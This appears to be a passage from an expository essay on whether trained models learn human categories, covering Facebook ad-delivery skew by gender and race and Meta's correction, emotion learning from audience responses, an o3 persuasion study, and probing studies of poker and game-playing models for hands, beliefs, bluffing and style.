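Personality was harder to predict. According to *Toward Psychoinformatics*, predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.29 to 0.43 for the "Big Five", the five traits psychologists most often measure. Later studies of other online traces found similar correlations. *Applying explainable artificial intelligence methods to models for diagnosing personal traits* cites a meta-analysis with correlations from 0.29 for agreeableness to 0.40 for extraversion.

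The regression is a linear probe trained on questionnaire scores, so its success shows only that a trait can be decoded. The decomposition was fitted only to reconstruct the table of Likes. It can't have added information about the users, so anything a probe can decode from the 100 numbers was already in the raw Likes.

A correlation of 0.40 means the predictions and the scores share 0.40², or 16%, of their variance. Sixteen unrelated clues that each have a correlation of 0.1 with a trait would together do equally well, because 16 × 0.1² = 0.16. For openness to experience, one clue might be a taste for poetry and another an interest in foreign films. The probe adds the clues into a single score, but the model may not combine them itself.

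In recent work on user embeddings, Kozaczuk and colleagues found latents, including ones for new parents, without labels like the trait scores that Kosinski and colleagues needed to find each direction. However, a baby changes what a household buys much more directly than openness does, so this method may not find personality traits.

### Advertisements that split by gender and race

A platform such as Facebook doesn't show an advertisement to everyone the advertiser wants to reach. It holds an auction for each space on a user's screen and ranks the competing advertisements by

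total value = bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted likelihood that this user will respond, for example by clicking. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, tested whether Facebook would deliver advertisements unevenly by gender or race when the advertiser had not requested this. In each comparison, they aimed the advertisements at equivalent mixed audiences, ran them at the same time with the same budget, and changed only the content.

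| Advertisement | People who saw it |
|---|---|
| Bodybuilding | Over 75% men |
| Cosmetics | Over 90% women |
| Country music albums | 80% white |
| Hip-hop albums | 13% white |
| Jobs in the lumber industry | Over 90% men, over 70% white |
| Supermarket cashier jobs | 85% women |
| Janitor jobs | Over 65% women, over 75% Black |

Facebook told advertisers the gender of their audience but not its race. The researchers therefore used North Carolina's voter register, which records race, to build an audience of white voters from some parts of the state and Black voters from others. They could then infer the race of the people who saw an advertisement from where it appeared.

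Keeping the budget equal mattered because the budget alone changed the audience. Men made up over 55% of the audience for the cheapest campaigns and under 45% for the most expensive, probably because other advertisers were bidding more for women.

The pictures caused most of the difference in the share of men who saw the bodybuilding and cosmetics advertisements. With only a web link and a blank image, the bodybuilding advertisement's audience was 48% men and the cosmetics advertisement's was 40%, and adding text made little difference. To test whether software was classifying the pictures, Ali and colleagues made some of them 98% transparent, so that users saw a white square. Among US users in general, advertisements with invisible pictures of stereotypically male subjects still reached an audience that was about 60% men, compared with about 45% for stereotypically female subjects. Users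 could not have been reacting to the pictures, so an automatic system must have classified them and predicted who would respond.

### A gender category or many small clues?

The system could have produced these audiences in at least three ways. Facebook users state their gender on their profiles, and the system may have received it as an input. It may instead have learned a direction for gender from people's clicks. Or it may have relied on many separate clues, such as that people who click on nail varnish also click on lipstick, without combining them into a category. An outside researcher sees only the totals for each advertisement, which would look the same in all three cases.

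Only the platform could intervene on the model to test whether it uses a single gender category or separate clues. If one gender direction is responsible, weakening it should reduce the split for cosmetics, lumber jobs and nursing jobs together. If the model uses separate clues, removing the link between nail varnish and lipstick should leave the split for lumber jobs unchanged.

Meta, which owns Facebook, has published work that comes close to probing its own embeddings. *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) describes a system for making the audience of a housing advertisement more like the group of people eligible to see it. The researchers first trained a two-tower model to predict clicks on advertisements, without any input that directly contained a user's gender or race or was derived from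 it. A second network, the controller, takes each user's embedding and data on which groups have so far seen too little of the advertisement, and outputs whether to raise the bid for that user.

The controller does not receive the user's gender or race. It was trained only on a total for each batch of viewers, with random noise added to protect their privacy. Even so, in a two-week test of the best version on Meta's platforms, the share of housing advertisements that were more than 10 percentage points off target fell by 76% for gender and 54% for race. The controller could hardly have done this unless the embeddings contained information about both.

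So gender and race can be decoded, at least roughly, from embeddings that Meta trained to predict clicks. Meta had estimated race from surnames and postcodes, so the controller may partly have learned to recognise neighbourhoods. Because the controller is a neural network, it could also have built a gender category from scattered clues that the click model never combines. The experiment changed bids, not embeddings, so it can't show whether the click predictions depend on gender.

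### How well the correction works

Meta built the system to settle a case that the US Department of Justice had brought over housing advertisements. It introduced the system in 2023 and later extended it to job and credit advertisements, as *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) recounts. The settlement measures an advertisement's deviation from its target as

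½ Σ |eligible share − actual share|

added up over the groups. If the eligible audience is half men and the actual one is 40% men, the deviation is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1), or 10%.

Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, tested the system from outside with 36 pairs of identical advertisements. They labelled one of each pair as housing, which switches the correction on. They used advertisements for other things, such as hair products, golf and university courses, because Meta's rules don't allow genuine housing advertisements to go unlabelled. In the 18 pairs that measured race, every labelled advertisement came within 10% of the target, while every unlabelled one missed it by more than 10%. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the target from the average of the labelled advertisements, which may make those advertisements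 look closer to it than they are. But this doesn't explain why labelled advertisements for such different things reached such similar audiences.

The voluntary extension had much less effect. The audience for a hair-product advertisement was normally 60–65% Black. That share fell to 43–44% with the housing label, but only to 55–60% with a job or credit label. On average, the correction also reduced the number of people who saw an advertisement by about 10% and raised the cost of reaching each person by 12%. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw less of the advertisement.

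The correction adjusts bids after the click model has made its predictions, so whatever that model has learned about gender or race stays in place and can still affect advertisements outside the scheme. The dispute extends beyond the United States. In *Meta'nın iş ilanı algoritmasındaki ayrımcılık Hollanda'da tescillendi*, an interview published by the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı in October 2026, Berty Bannor, a lawyer at a Dutch women's rights organisation, said that the Netherlands' human rights institute had found gender discrimination in Meta's delivery of job advertisements. She also described tests by the campaign group Global Witness, which found a gender split even for real vacancies advertised with gender-neutral pictures and wording, so stereotyped pictures are evidently not the only cause.

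### Learning about emotions from likes and comments

A person's feelings change more from one advertisement to the next than traits such as gender and personality do. Some researchers have trained models to predict how audiences respond to a video, then tested whether the models had become better at recognising emotions.

The first results were mixed. In *Large Content and Behavior Models to Understand, Simulate, and Optimize Content*, Khandelwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2023) connected Vicuna, a language model with 13 billion parameters, to a video encoder and trained it on YouTube data that included likes, views and how often people replayed each scene. Its accuracy at naming the topic of a video advertisement rose from 12% to 42%, and at naming the persuasion strategy from 27% to 33%. Its accuracy at naming the emotion fell from 10.5% to 7.1% with 30 emotions to choose from, and from 68%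 to 59% when the researchers grouped similar emotions. But it predicted the sentiment of viewers' comments better than Vicuna did (73% against 66%). A model can apparently get better at predicting how an audience will react without getting better at labelling the emotion in the video.

The comparison with Vicuna also can't separate the effect of the responses from that of the videos. Singh, Baths and Shah (2024), in *Teaching Human Behavior Improves Content Understanding Abilities of VLMs*, added a control for this. They trained a video-and-language model on 730,000 images and videos from Reddit and YouTube, together with likes, views and popular comments. They trained a second copy on the same images and videos, with the same automatic descriptions, but without the likes, views or comments. The table gives accuracy on three emotion tests that neither copy was specifically trained for.

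| Test | Chance | Original model | Copy without responses | Copy with responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoEmotion-8 | 12.5% | 29.7% | 29.8% | 41.4% |
| CAER | 14.3% | 27.2% | 27.3% | 51.0% |
| Ekman-6 | 16.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% | 49.3% |

Almost all of the improvement came from the responses. For the topics of advertisements, only about half of it did. Training without responses raised accuracy from 43% to 51%, while training with them raised it to 60%. When the researchers trained all the models on the emotion tests, the response-trained model's advantage over the control shrank to between 0.6 and 3.2 percentage points. The model therefore learned distinctions that people make from audience responses, but the control learned nearly the same ones from labelled examples.

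This is weaker evidence than a horror latent in a model that has only item numbers, because a comment such as "I cried at the end" names the feeling, and the original model had already learned words for emotions from text. A smaller experiment by Singh and colleagues partly avoids the first problem. They also trained the model to predict which parts of a picture people look at, using gaze records, which don't describe anyone's feelings. This improved its recognition of emotions too, though by less. But the gaze training may only have helped the model apply emotion concepts it already had.

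The tests also concern the emotion in a video, not the state of a particular viewer. A model could represent that a scene is sad without representing that a viewer has just lost her father and will find it unbearable.

### Persuading people without working out what they think

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason not to conclude that a system understands people because it is good at getting them to respond. The study tested o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, which is a general language model and was not trained specifically on clicks or purchases.

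In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The persuader knows nine facts about the proposals, and the target knows only five of them. Two of the four missing facts would win the target over, but the other two would push the target towards a different proposal, so revealing everything fails. The persuader therefore has to know what the target wants and already knows. In some games this information is on the screen, and in others the persuader has to ask for it.

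Someone who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly repeating some, succeeds only if the two harmful facts never come up and both helpful ones do. The probability is

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ]

The first factor is the chance of avoiding the harmful facts, and the second is the chance of including both helpful ones among the seven that remain. Their product is highest at six facts, at about 7.5%.

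| Target | What the target knows and wants | Success of o3 | Success of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that responds only to relevant facts | Shown | 65% | 22% |
| Program that responds only to relevant facts | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | Shown | 66% | 35% |
| People playing a role with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with their own values | Shown | 94% | 54% |
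| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |

Against the program, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. Against people, it succeeded about half the time, but its lead over human persuaders was statistically significant only when that information was shown on the screen. The 94% comes from only 18 games.

With role-playing targets and hidden information, o3 asked about the target's knowledge or values an average of 0.4 times per game and stated 4.4 facts. Moore and colleagues calculated that the program would have chosen o3's proposal in 2% of those games. They conclude that persuasion can work without explicit reasoning about minds, for example through rhetoric. Part of the gap between the program and people arises because the program always kept its first choice when two proposals looked equally good, whereas a person could go along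 with the persuader without losing anything.

The result doesn't show that o3 lacks the categories of belief and desire. When it could see what the program knew and wanted, it chose the right facts about three times as often as people did. It was weak at finding out what the program knew and wanted, which Moore and colleagues say could also reflect poor planning over several steps or trouble with such an unhelpful partner. Newer models may do better.

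Advertising is closer to the games with human targets, because a message can succeed for many reasons. A customer who clicks on a holiday offer with a countdown clock might believe the offer is about to end, fear missing out or have already decided to book. Each of these could produce the same click rate, so a model could learn that countdown clocks predict clicks without representing any of them.

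## Do poker models represent hands, odds and hidden cards?

Researchers can check a poker model against the rules, the odds and the hidden cards, because the record of a simulated game shows exactly what everyone held. No similar record shows what a customer believes about a countdown clock. Poker is an imperfect-information game, meaning that players don't see everything relevant, such as each other's cards. Researchers can judge a guess about those cards by comparing it with the belief state, which is the set of probabilities that someone should assign to the hidden facts, given everything observed so far.

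### The odds of facing a king

Kuhn poker is small enough to work through by hand. The deck has only a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card, and the third card stays hidden. Suppose you hold the queen and your opponent acts first. She can bet another chip or check, which means passing without betting. She always bets a king, and she bets a jack one time in three. Before she acts, she is equally likely to have either card. If she bets, then

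P(king | bet) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × ⅓) = ¾

If she checks, she must have the jack.

After her bet, the pot holds three chips and it costs you one to call. If you call, you win three chips a quarter of the time and lose one the rest of the time, so on average calling is worth the same as folding. If she bet half of her jacks instead, the chance of a king would be ⅔, and a call would gain you a third of a chip on average.

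The belief state depends on the evidence, not on what anyone thinks. If you panic and feel certain that she has the king, you have a belief in the everyday sense, but the belief state is still ¾. A model that represents the ¾ matches a quantity from probability theory. To match the everyday category of belief, it would also have to represent what players believe when they are wrong.

Kamel and colleagues argue that a model trained to predict poker records needs the belief state. If *h* is the record so far and *z* stands for the hidden cards, the correct prediction is

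P(next event | *h*) = Σ P(next event | *z*, *h*) × P(*z* | *h*)

where the last term is the belief state. This shows what a perfect prediction must equal, but a model could reach the same number another way. It might learn how often a certain pattern of betting leads to a fold, without working out which cards produce the pattern. The Othello models that confused boards with the same legal moves took a similar shortcut.

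### Two million hands played by programs

Kamel and colleagues trained a GPT-2-style transformer with 87 million parameters on simulated hands of six-player Texas Hold'em, in which each player combines two private cards with up to five shared ones. They hid some items in the text record of each hand and had the model fill them in. The simulated players never adapted to each other.

The researchers first probed for hand rank, such as "pair" or "three of a kind". They typically used four categories, because straights and flushes were too rare to test. A linear probe was right about 80% of the time and a two-layer probe about 98%. They then hid everyone's private cards except one player's and trained a two-layer probe to read that player's chance of winning. Its outputs correlated at 0.59 with estimates from simulated games, so the two share about 35% of their variance.

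A player's hand rank follows from cards already in the record, so the two-layer probe could have computed it itself, as in the earlier flush example. The linear probe's 80% is harder to explain this way. Whether a seven makes a pair depends on whether there is another seven, and a linear probe can't detect such combinations in a plain list of cards. But the number of shared cards could account for part of the 80%, since pairs are more common when there are more cards to match. Even an untrained network mixes its inputs in ways that can let a linear probe detect some combinations.

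Kamel and colleagues limited the number of examples of common hands, tested the probes on hands that neither the model nor the probe had trained on, and repeated the hand-rank test with five random seeds. These steps make it unlikely that the probes succeeded by always guessing the most common rank, by memorising hands or by luck. However, they report no probe on an untrained network, no probe on the raw cards and no control task with random labels, so we can't tell how much of the 98% comes from the poker model. They also didn't change a representation to see whether the model's predictions changed, so the results don't show that the model uses these representations to make predictions.

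Both signals are strongest in the earliest layers and fade after about the first five. Kamel and colleagues suggest that later layers discard whatever isn't needed to fill in the missing item. They may be right, but the earliest layers are also closest to the input, so we would see the same pattern if the probes were computing both signals from the cards.

### What the Othello studies did differently

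The poker study follows *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and probed it for the state of the board. That paper did include an untrained network, on which nonlinear probes got about 26% of squares wrong. The error on the trained network was 1.7%, according to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025). The 2022 paper also altered the network's representation of the board to test whether its moves depended on that representation. According to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023), probes read the Othello board best from deep layers, the opposite of the pattern in poker. In a one-layer network, probes could decode the board, but the representation had no effect on the choice of move.

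*How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compared the Othello probes with a stricter baseline, which tracks where players placed discs but not the flips. That baseline is right about 80% of the time. A nonlinear probe for black, white and empty squares scored 89%, less than half of the possible improvement over the baseline. A linear probe scored 75%, worse than the baseline. But a linear probe for "mine", "theirs" and "empty", from the point of view of the player about to move, was right 99% of the time.

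The network represented the board, but it classified discs by whose they were rather than by colour. The linear probes did poorly because researchers probed for the wrong human category. The gap between the two poker probes could have a similar cause, and a better choice of categories might close it.

### Winning chances are not yet beliefs about cards

The probe for winning chances seems closer to a belief state, but it may instead measure a hand's chance of beating a random card. In the Kuhn example, your queen beats one of the two cards your opponent could hold, so this chance is ½ whether she bets or checks. In the belief state, however, your chance of having the better card is ¼ after a bet and 1 after a check.

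If the simulations behind the 0.59 figure dealt random cards to the opponents, as simple estimates of winning chances do, then the correct answers did not depend on the betting. A model could match them perfectly without inferring anything about the opponents' hands. A better test would change the betting while keeping the visible cards fixed, and check whether the model's estimate changes by the right amount. Kamel and colleagues did not run this test or probe for opponents' hidden cards.

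*IRumAI* (Mohan, 2026) looks for hidden cards in a program that plays Indian rummy. Players collect sets and runs, and on each turn they take either an unseen card from the deck or the top card of an open discard pile. The program first imitated a scripted player and then learned by playing against two weaker ones. Mohan trained a linear probe to identify the opponent's 13 cards. The 13 cards the probe rated most likely included 47% of the opponent's hand, compared with 37% for a baseline that treats all cards not known to be elsewhere as equally likely.

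Mohan's conclusion that the network infers more than public information alone can determine goes too far. When an opponent takes the seven of hearts from the open pile, everybody knows where it is, and the program receives a list of such cards as part of its input. The baseline, as Mohan describes it, gives these cards no extra weight, so some or all of the probe's lead over the baseline may come from copying the list. A linear probe trained on the program's raw input would show how much of that lead is left.

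### Several kinds of pair

Kamel and colleagues also plotted the first layer's activity in two dimensions, with a colour for each hand rank. Hands of the same rank tended to appear close together, but pairs formed several separate clusters. The researchers think each cluster contains particular pairs, such as jacks or kings.

The nonlinear probe could reach 98% even if the model has no single category of "pair", because it can learn to give the same label to several unconnected clusters. This is harder for a linear probe, which may explain part of the gap between their scores.

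A poker player who wants to win should treat some hands somewhat differently even when both are pairs. *No-Regret Strategy Solving in Imperfect-Information Games via Pre-Trained Embedding* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two such hands. One player holds the ace and nine of spades, and the shared cards are the nine of hearts and the jack and queen of spades. The other holds the ace and ten of spades, and the shared cards are the ten of hearts and the same jack and queen. The king of spades would give the second player a straight flush, the best type of hand in the game, but would give the first only a flush.

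However, the clusters may reflect shared card symbols rather than strategy. Every record of a pair of kings contains the symbol for a king twice, and the first layer has done little more than read the symbols. If the model groups hands by strength, a pair of kings should be closer to a pair of queens than to a pair of twos. If it groups them by symbol, a pair of kings should be close to hands that contain a king and no pair. The colours in the plots show only hand rank, so they can't show which grouping the model uses.

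### Asking a language model and looking inside it

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) tested three open, general-purpose language models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. None is a model of betting, but the study has a raw-input control and tests whether the models use the information the probes detect.

| Game | Hidden facts |
|---|---|
| Two players repeatedly choose A or B, and the payoffs depend on both choices | The opponent's strategy or type |
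| Kuhn poker with three players, 20 cards and up to three rounds of betting | An opponent's card |
| The Chameleon, in which four players give one-word clues to a secret word that one of them doesn't know | The secret word and the player who doesn't know it |

The researchers trained linear probes on each model's activity just before it chose an action, and also asked the model to state its estimate in words. The probes were more accurate than the stated estimates in four of five comparisons, including the one on the equilibrium of the A-or-B game. The exception was the secret word, for which the researchers couldn't train an ordinary probe and used a cruder method.

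Comparing probes with the models' answers in words favours the probes. The poker probe was trained on about 1,300 games with the right answers supplied, so it could learn how these opponents bet. When a model answered in words, it had seen only the current game. Suppose a model playing three-card Kuhn poker records only that the opponent bet. A probe trained on many finished games would learn that players who bet have the king three times in four, and it would output ¾ even though the model doesn't represent those odds.

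To check for this, Sobotka and colleagues trained a linear predictor directly on the payoffs and past actions. It did almost as well as the probe at estimating the opponent's strategy, which is little more than a count of how often she chose A. But it did no better than chance on the equilibrium or the opponent's type, where the probe did much better. Llama must therefore have done some of the computation needed to find these two. They ran this control only on Llama and only in the A-or-B games, so the objection still applies to the poker card.

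The opponent's type is the most convincing case. The prompt included the strategy of each type. In one game, the first type played A 28% of the time and the second type 63%. These numbers were different in every game, so a probe couldn't learn a fixed link between an action and a type. The model had to compare the opponent's record with the two strategies. The probes identified the type more than 75% of the time in the larger models. Accuracy fell below 65% when each type had one strategy for "blue" rounds and another for "red" ones, and a nonlinear probe showed the same decline.

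### How the estimates change during a game

In that example, each A should multiply the odds of the second type by 0.63/0.28, or 2.25, and each B should multiply them by 0.37/0.72, or about 0.51. This is Bayes' rule, the same calculation that turned even odds into three to one after the bet in Kuhn poker. Sobotka and colleagues correlated the changes in the models' estimates with the changes that the rule requires. (They used logarithms of the odds, so that successive changes add up.)

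The probes' estimates followed the rule fairly well at first, and better than the models' answers in words did. But the correlation fell to less than half its starting value by round 10 of the A-or-B games, and by the third turn in poker and The Chameleon. In the A-or-B games, Llama's changes were about the right size early on but later became too small. A poker player who updates like this would be slow to notice that an opponent she thought was cautious was betting with any hand.

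Llama also didn't store all of the opponent's actions equally well. After 15 rounds, a probe needed about 20 passes through its training data to learn to read the first and latest actions, and more for those in the middle. People who memorise a list also remember the beginning and end best. Against an opponent with a fixed strategy, however, every round is equally informative, so the belief state doesn't depend on the order of the actions. The result only suggests a human-like bias, because it shows how easily a probe can read each action, not how much each one affects Llama's choice.

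### Good estimates, weak effects

The researchers tested whether the models use these estimates by adding the probe's direction to a model's activity to represent the opponent having a different strategy or a higher card. They then checked whether the model's choices moved towards those it made when the opponent really had that strategy or a higher card. The choices moved this way in about 70% of trials in the A-or-B games, where chance is 50%, and in about 50% for gpt-oss in poker.

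The effect on payoffs doesn't depend on finding the right direction to change. In about 95% of the A-or-B games, a player who chose the best action according to the probe's estimate would have had a higher expected payoff than the model. For Llama, following the estimate would have achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with knowledge of the opponent's true strategy. Llama's own play closed only 34.4% of the gap between random choice and the best possible play.

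Some of this failure is unrelated to opponents, because Llama favoured the action labelled "A" even when the researchers listed "B" first. Newer models may do better. If GPT-5.4 mini had acted on its stated estimate, its expected payoff would have risen in only 8.5% of two-action games, but in 28.1% of three-action games.

One result suggests that a model can respond well to an opponent without classifying the opponent by type. In the hardest version of the A-or-B games, the prompt described the two types only by their payoffs, and the probes did worst at telling them apart. Yet Llama chose the best action 94% of the time, more often than in the easier versions. Sobotka and colleagues suggest that it may have relied directly on the payoffs and the opponent's past actions. If so, an observer who saw only its good play might wrongly conclude that it had sorted opponents into categories.

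They call the probes' estimates "internal beliefs" but warn that these need not be beliefs in the sense used in philosophy of mind. They define an internal belief as any estimate a linear probe can read from the activity that feeds into the choice of action, whether or not the model uses it. This differs greatly from belief as Dennett describes it, since his intentional strategy works only because people usually act on what they believe.

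### Does the grouping come from people or from the game?

Designers of poker programs have long grouped hands because the full game can be too large to solve directly. Two-player no-limit Texas Hold'em, for example, has around 10¹⁶⁵ positions in its game tree. In this method, called game abstraction, a program treats similar situations as one, solves the smaller game and applies the solution to the original. It usually groups hands of similar strength, much as a person might think of hands as "strong", "middling" or "weak".

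In *Domain-Independent Game Abstraction using Word Embedding Techniques*, Kim and Sandholm (2026) tested whether such groups would appear without anyone specifying them. They computed an equilibrium for Kuhn poker with 256 cards, which is a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone. They then generated a billion hands from it and treated each deal or bet as a word in a text. A method called GloVe gave every word a list of 50 numbers, based on which other words occur near it. GloVe treated the cards' numbers as arbitrary names, yet the nearest neighbours of card 127 were all between 119 and 126.

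The records used to train GloVe contained no human play, so a grouping by strength doesn't have to come from human thought. Cards of similar strength lead to similar bets and results, and the records also included how many chips each player won or lost, a direct clue to strength. If Kamel and colleagues' model grouped hands by strength, that would be weak evidence that it had learned how people think about poker.

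Kim and Sandholm also compared the learned groups with groups made by sorting cards by strength and cutting the list into equal parts. The simpler method produced strategies that were harder for an ideal opponent to exploit. The learned groups generally did better than random ones.

Fu and colleagues replaced fixed groups of hands with degrees of membership. Each hand's strategy is a mixture of several shared strategies, with weights that add up to 1. In a simplified version of Hold'em, the resulting strategies were harder to exploit than those from three methods that used fixed groups and the same amount of storage. They trained the embeddings to predict how often hands win, so the grouping by strength was built in. But the result shows that blurred boundaries can help a model play well, so they are not by themselves a sign that it has copied human categories.

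The evidence from human data is inconclusive too. Kim and Sandholm also applied GloVe to chess games between experts, treating each move as an arbitrary word. For the move in which a pawn captures on d8 and becomes a queen, all seven nearest neighbours were captures, and five also turned a pawn into another piece. People use these categories, but the rules of chess define them, so a program trained on its own games might learn them too.

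Kim and Sandholm suggest that human play could reveal how people simplify a game. To learn this, researchers would need cases where people group cards differently from how the game's structure would favour grouping them. Suppose people playing the 256-card game bet much more boldly with any card from 200 upwards, because 200 is a round number. A model trained on their bets should separate card 199 from card 200 more sharply than it separates 198 from 199. The rules give no special importance to round numbers, so this sharper separation would have to come from the players.

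## Do game models represent bluffing, playing style and skill?

To a poker player, a bluff is a bet on a weak hand meant to make her opponent believe the hand is strong. A program could make the same bets with the same cards without representing anybody's beliefs, so counting its bluffs can't show whether it has the human category.

### How often to bet a jack

In three-card Kuhn poker, bluffs follow from simple arithmetic. As before, the player who acts first always bets a king, but suppose she now bets a jack with probability *b*. Her opponent always calls with a king, and calls with a queen with probability *c*. If she checks a jack, she loses the pot. If she bets it, she loses another chip to a king or to a queen that calls, but wins the two chips in the pot from a queen that folds. Betting a jack is therefore worth

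½ × (−1) + ½ × (2(1 − *c*) − *c*) = ½(1 − 3*c*)

chips more than checking it. For her opponent, calling the bet with a queen is worth (3*b* − 1)/(1 + *b*) chips more than folding.

If her opponent never calls with a queen, each jack she bets gains half a chip on average, so a program that shifts towards profitable moves will start betting jacks. Once it bets more than a third of them, calling with a queen becomes profitable. Once its opponent calls with more than a third of queens, betting a jack loses money.

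Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), the method behind most strong poker programs, makes these adjustments systematically. At each decision it adds up how much more each alternative would have earned, then chooses the alternatives with higher totals more often. In two-player games where one side wins what the other loses, the average strategy approaches an equilibrium, which here means betting with a jack a third of the time and calling with a queen a third of the time. The calculation uses only cards, chips and frequencies, and none of its quantities represents deception.

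### Pluribus and the opponent's point of view

In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm (2019) used a variant of CFR to train Pluribus, a program that plays six-player no-limit Texas Hold'em. Pluribus learned its basic strategy in eight days of self-play. It then played 10,000 hands against groups of five elite professionals and won an average of about five chips a hand, in games where the larger compulsory bet was 100 chips.

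Brown told the BBC that when Pluribus bluffs, it "doesn't view it as deceptive or dishonest", according to ITPro's *AI can play poker, but I’m neither shaken nor stirred*. He described bluffing as mathematical behaviour that makes the most money. However, Pluribus's calculation does include the opponents' point of view. In each situation, it computes how likely it would have been to reach that point with each hand it could hold. These are the probabilities that an observer who knew its strategy should assign to its cards. Pluribus then works out a strategy for all of those hands together, so that its bets don't reveal which one it has, and then picks the action for its real hand.

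Pluribus therefore computes what others could infer about its cards, which is part of what a human bluffer thinks about. But Brown and Sandholm built this step in, so Pluribus isn't evidence that a program would learn to do it. The probabilities also don't depend on who the opponents are or what they actually think. A human player bluffs less against someone who calls every bet, and stops if she notices that her opponent has glimpsed her card. Pluribus doesn't adapt to its opponents' habits, and it receives no information about the glimpse.

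Its play supported the professionals' view that most players shouldn't merely call the compulsory bet at the start of a hand, but it departed from human practice in other ways. It often opened a betting round after ending the previous one with a call. Players traditionally regard this move, known as a "donk bet", as a mistake. Facebook (2019) quoted one of its opponents, Michael Gagliano, as saying that it made several plays that "humans simply are not making at all". Its bluffs probably resemble human ones because the game rewards bluffing, not because it plays like a person in general.

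### Two ways to count bluffs

*Analysis of Bluffing by DQN and CFR in Leduc Hold'em Poker* (Začiragić, Plaat and Batenburg, 2025) compared CFR with a deep Q-network (DQN), which learns to estimate how much each action will earn. The two programs used a full 52-card deck to play Leduc Hold'em, a small version of poker in which each player has one private card and both share one public card. They trained against each other for 100,000 games and then played another 100,000 for the analysis.

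The simpler definition counted any raise with a card below ten and no pair as a bluff. Under the stricter one, a bluff had to be misleading, meaning that the hand was weaker than an observer would expect given the hands that usually lead to the same action. It also had to pay better than checking or calling. A raise with a pair counted as misleading if the hand was more than half a standard deviation weaker than the average pair played that way. If over 70% of raises were made with pairs, any raise without a pair counted as misleading.

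| | CFR | DQN |
|---|---|---|
| Successful bluffs, simpler definition | 36% | 34% |
| Successful bluffs, stricter definition | 37% | 39% |

CFR attempted more bluffs than DQN under both definitions. A bluff counted as successful if the opponent folded immediately. Začiragić and colleagues conclude that bluffing comes from the game rather than from a particular algorithm, which fits the arithmetic of Kuhn poker.

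The simpler definition counts too many raises as bluffs, though. Eight of the thirteen ranks are below ten, so a program that raised at random would seem to be bluffing in about 60% of its raises. Before the public card appears, a nine beats seven of the other ranks and loses to only five, so few players would consider a raise with it a bluff. Yet CFR's supposed bluffs were most common with sevens, eights and nines. The success rates mainly measure how often the opponent folds to a raise, since the opponent can't see the card.

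The stricter definition is closer to the human category because it refers to what an observer would believe. But the researchers calculated those beliefs from the finished games and did not look for them inside either program. To find a representation of bluffing, they could compare identical raises made with strong and weak hands. A probe could easily separate these using information about the card alone, so it would also have to predict something the card doesn't determine, such as the program's estimate of whether the opponent will fold a better hand.

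### Aggressive players made from random numbers

Poker players also sort each other by style. An aggressive player bets and raises often, while a passive one mostly checks and calls. In *Towards Learning Representations of Policies in Two-Player Zero-Sum Imperfect-Information Games*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether embeddings of players reflected this difference. They made 1,000 artificial players for Kuhn poker by filling neural networks with random numbers, scaled so that the players' behaviour varied.

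One encoder was trained to compress each network's weights into a short list of numbers, called an embedding, and to rebuild the weights from it. A second encoder was trained on records of play to produce similar embeddings for games by the same player and dissimilar ones for games by different players. When the researchers plotted the embeddings, aggressive players were clearly separate from passive ones in the embeddings made from game records, but not in those made from weights.

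The weights fully determine how a player acts, so they must contain information about how aggressive the player is. But two networks can play identically with very different weights, for example if they have the same internal units in a different order. Training an encoder to reconstruct the weights therefore does little to make it place these two players close together. What an encoder is trained to preserve partly determines whether a playing style appears in its embedding.

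Using the encoder that read games, a classifier sorted players into five levels of aggression with 80% accuracy in Kuhn poker and 56% in Leduc, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple count of bets and raises might do as well, because the researchers defined aggression as the frequency of these actions, and the encoder's input includes them. Wang and colleagues also note that betting frequency describes a Kuhn player almost completely, because the player has so little else to decide.

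We can't learn much about human styles from these random players. One of them might bet every jack and fold every king, which no person trying to win would do. Someone who calls a human player aggressive usually means that she bets hands others would check, and may also expect her to be confident or experienced. Random players don't have these other traits, and the researchers chose where to divide the players' levels of aggression. Only records of real players could show whether people fall into a few recognisable styles or vary continuously.

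People also use an opponent's style to decide how to play against them. Wang and colleagues tested whether the embeddings could help with this by using them to choose a counter-strategy from a library of 450 players. In Leduc, these choices earned 0.935 on average, compared with 0.923 for always using the player with the best average result. A perfect choice would have earned 1.899. The embeddings were therefore of little use for choosing a counter-strategy, although they identified the right opponent out of 500 players up to 58% of the time.

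Pluribus contains something like styles, because its designers put them in. When it searches ahead, it assumes each player may continue with Pluribus's standard strategy or with a version of it biased towards folding, calling or raising.

### Recognising a chess player

Chess websites hold billions of games between people. Maia is a family of models trained on such games to predict the moves that people play, including their mistakes, rather than the best moves. Researchers have adapted it to individual players, and *Matilda* (2026) summarises the results. Further training on one person's games raised the model's accuracy in predicting that person's moves by 4–5 percentage points, but required at least 5,000 games. With about 1,000 games, the unadapted model often predicted moves better. A later method, Maia4All, starts from "prototype" players similar to the target player and needs only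 about 20 games. Other researchers have built models that accurately identify players from their games.

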